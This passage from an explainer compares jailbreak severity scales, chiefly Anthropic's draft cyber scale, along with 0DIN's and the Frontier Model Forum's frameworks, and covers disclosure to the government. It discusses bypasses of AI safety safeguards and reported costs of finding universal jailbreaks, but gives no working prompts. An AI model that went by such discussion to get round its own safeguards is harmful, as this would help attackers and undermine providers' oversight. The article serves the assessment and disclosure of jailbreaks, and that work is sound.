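| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | Fairly low, though nobody has reported how far it extends |
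| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Probably high, if the request was as simple as it sounds |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | High after 12 June, when Anthropic described the technique publicly |

The first and third axes concern different kinds of skill. Capability gain measures whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers. The score is lower if most of the output is wrong and an expert has to pick out the useful parts. Ease of weaponization measures how much skill with language models the attacker needs to get that output and turn it into an attack.

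If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the assessor stops and records CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been. Without this rule, the Amazon technique might have earned a fairly serious rating for being simple and well known. The rule generalizes the argument Anthropic made in June. That is convenient for the company, but the rule is sound, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is rarely an emergency.

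For other jailbreaks, the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it if the output is dangerous enough on its own, if the provider can't quickly block the technique, or if someone could combine the technique with another known weakness. It is less clear whether they can raise the level of a jailbreak with no capability gain, because the scoring has already ended for those.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

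### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic also uses the real vulnerability Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's level can change over time. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs used to record their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record specially written text.

Suppose that in December 2021 someone had jailbroken a model and got it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then, so the capability gain would have been large. If the technique worked on nothing else, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. Assessors could still raise the final level, because the draft lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

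If someone uses a jailbreak to find the same flaw today, the model does the same thing as before, but the capability gain is zero because Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner can detect it. The assessor records CJS-0 and doesn't score the other axes.

This is a sensible way to judge the output, but an attacker can reuse a jailbreak on other software. A technique that could have uncovered Log4Shell in 2021 might uncover a different unknown flaw today. Testing it on Log4Shell wouldn't show whether it can, because a current model may recognise that flaw from its training data. An assessor should therefore try the technique on flaws that aren't yet public before scoring it zero. The same test would have settled much of the argument about Amazon's report.

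### Who sets the baseline?

Capability gain depends on what the assessor counts as already available. Anthropic's draft mentions scanners, public attack tools and other widely available models, but someone still has to choose which ones to compare, and in June Anthropic made that choice itself.

Weak safeguards at one company could lower the severity scores of jailbreaks at all the others. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a search costing more than $14,200 found none for Fable 5. If assessors count anything that a jailbroken Grok will do as widely available, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that produces the same help will score zero. That score may be accurate for an attacker who can switch to Grok, but each company could then excuse its own jailbreaks by pointing to a competitor's.

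A better baseline would include only what other models do without a jailbreak. Anthropic met this standard in its June comparison, at least for finding the flaws, since it said the other models didn't need a bypass.

### What publication does to the score

Publishing a jailbreak gives it the maximum discoverability score, so its severity rating can rise without any change to the model. This is reasonable if the rating is meant to indicate how urgently a provider should respond. It also gives providers another reason to want finders to keep quiet.

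The draft seems to give two conflicting discoverability scores to an easy technique that its finder reports privately. A jailbreak scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but it scores the maximum if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. A simple request to fix some code could meet both conditions. The maximum score should take priority, because one person's silence doesn't stop other people from trying the same thing, as Nasr's team found with ChatGPT.

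Anthropic made the Amazon technique easier to find by describing it on 12 June, more than two weeks before announcing the new classifier. It had already switched off Fable 5, so nobody could use the description against the model during that time. Few providers could rule out misuse so completely.

### Can a provider grade itself?

The rule against lowering the total does little to stop a provider from scoring its own jailbreaks too low, because a single zero for capability gain ends the process. Publishing the draft partly answers Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about secret grading standards, but outsiders also need to see how Anthropic applies the draft.

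After fixing a jailbreak, it could publish the four scores and the models it used for comparison, while keeping the prompt private. The finder could then dispute a score, and a body such as CAISI could check it. In *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), on his security blog El lado del mal, Chema Alonso writes that the scale is used to assess submissions to Anthropic's new reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks, so the programme could supply many of the examples needed to test the scale. Alonso expects the scale to make the real impact of jailbreaks easier to understand, because many papers only test techniques against standard lists of forbidden requests.

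Independent assessors won't always agree on severity. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled its proposal on CVSS, a scale for rating software flaws. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak different CVSS scores, but readers could see which components they disagreed about.

Mozilla's bug bounty, 0DIN, already uses a different scale. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique from 0 to 10 on how many models and vendors it affects, how many subjects it works on, and how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak that works on every chatbot would score high for the number of models and vendors affected. It might still score zero on Anthropic's scale if weaker chatbots gave equally useful answers and assessors included those chatbots in the baseline. 0DIN's scale is therefore more useful for deciding how many companies to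 warn, while Anthropic's is more useful for deciding whether an attacker has gained anything.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has since released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari writes in *Explained* that, like Anthropic's draft, it covers attempts to bypass a model's cybersecurity safeguards. The forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

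Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two proposals strikingly similar, but couldn't confirm that Anthropic helped write the second. The forum uses almost the same four axes, scored from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood, then combines the two into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again limits the final rating. The forum warns that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, only that companies should deal with it through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

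The forum's capability scale may cause confusion because a jailbreak that completely unlocked a weak model could fit the descriptions of both the top and bottom scores. A jailbreak gets a 3 if the model can carry out attacks about as well as it could without safeguards, and a zero if it offers nothing beyond existing tools. Anthropic avoids this overlap by basing its top score on how much the output would help an expert.

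If the forum's members adopt the framework, jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 could get comparable ratings. Even with a shared scale written by the largest providers, it would still be unclear who assigns the ratings.

### What the government will hear about next time

Anthropic promised to tell government officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards so that officials can test them. It also agreed to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, and is setting up a team to watch around the clock for jailbreak reports in its main channels.

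Anthropic will also take part in a cybersecurity vulnerability clearinghouse shared by several government agencies. Section 2(d) of President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI innovation and security established it, ten days before the government suspended Fable 5. Anthropic lists the clearinghouse among its plans for sharing information about safeguards, but doesn't say whether it will handle jailbreaks or only flaws in ordinary software. It differs from the clearinghouse Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, which would notify every affected company and pay finders.

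The government hasn't adopted a public severity scale. According to Semafor's *View*, the White House discussed a framework for assessing the cyber risks of frontier models with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details. It is asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Semafor also cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the assessments would cover only the top models from US developers. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the details might reveal what the government knows about attacking computers. But companies can't prepare for a suspension if they don't know what would trigger one, and neither can researchers deciding whether to report a jailbreak.

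Anyone who reports a serious cyber jailbreak to Anthropic should now expect the company to tell the US government about it.
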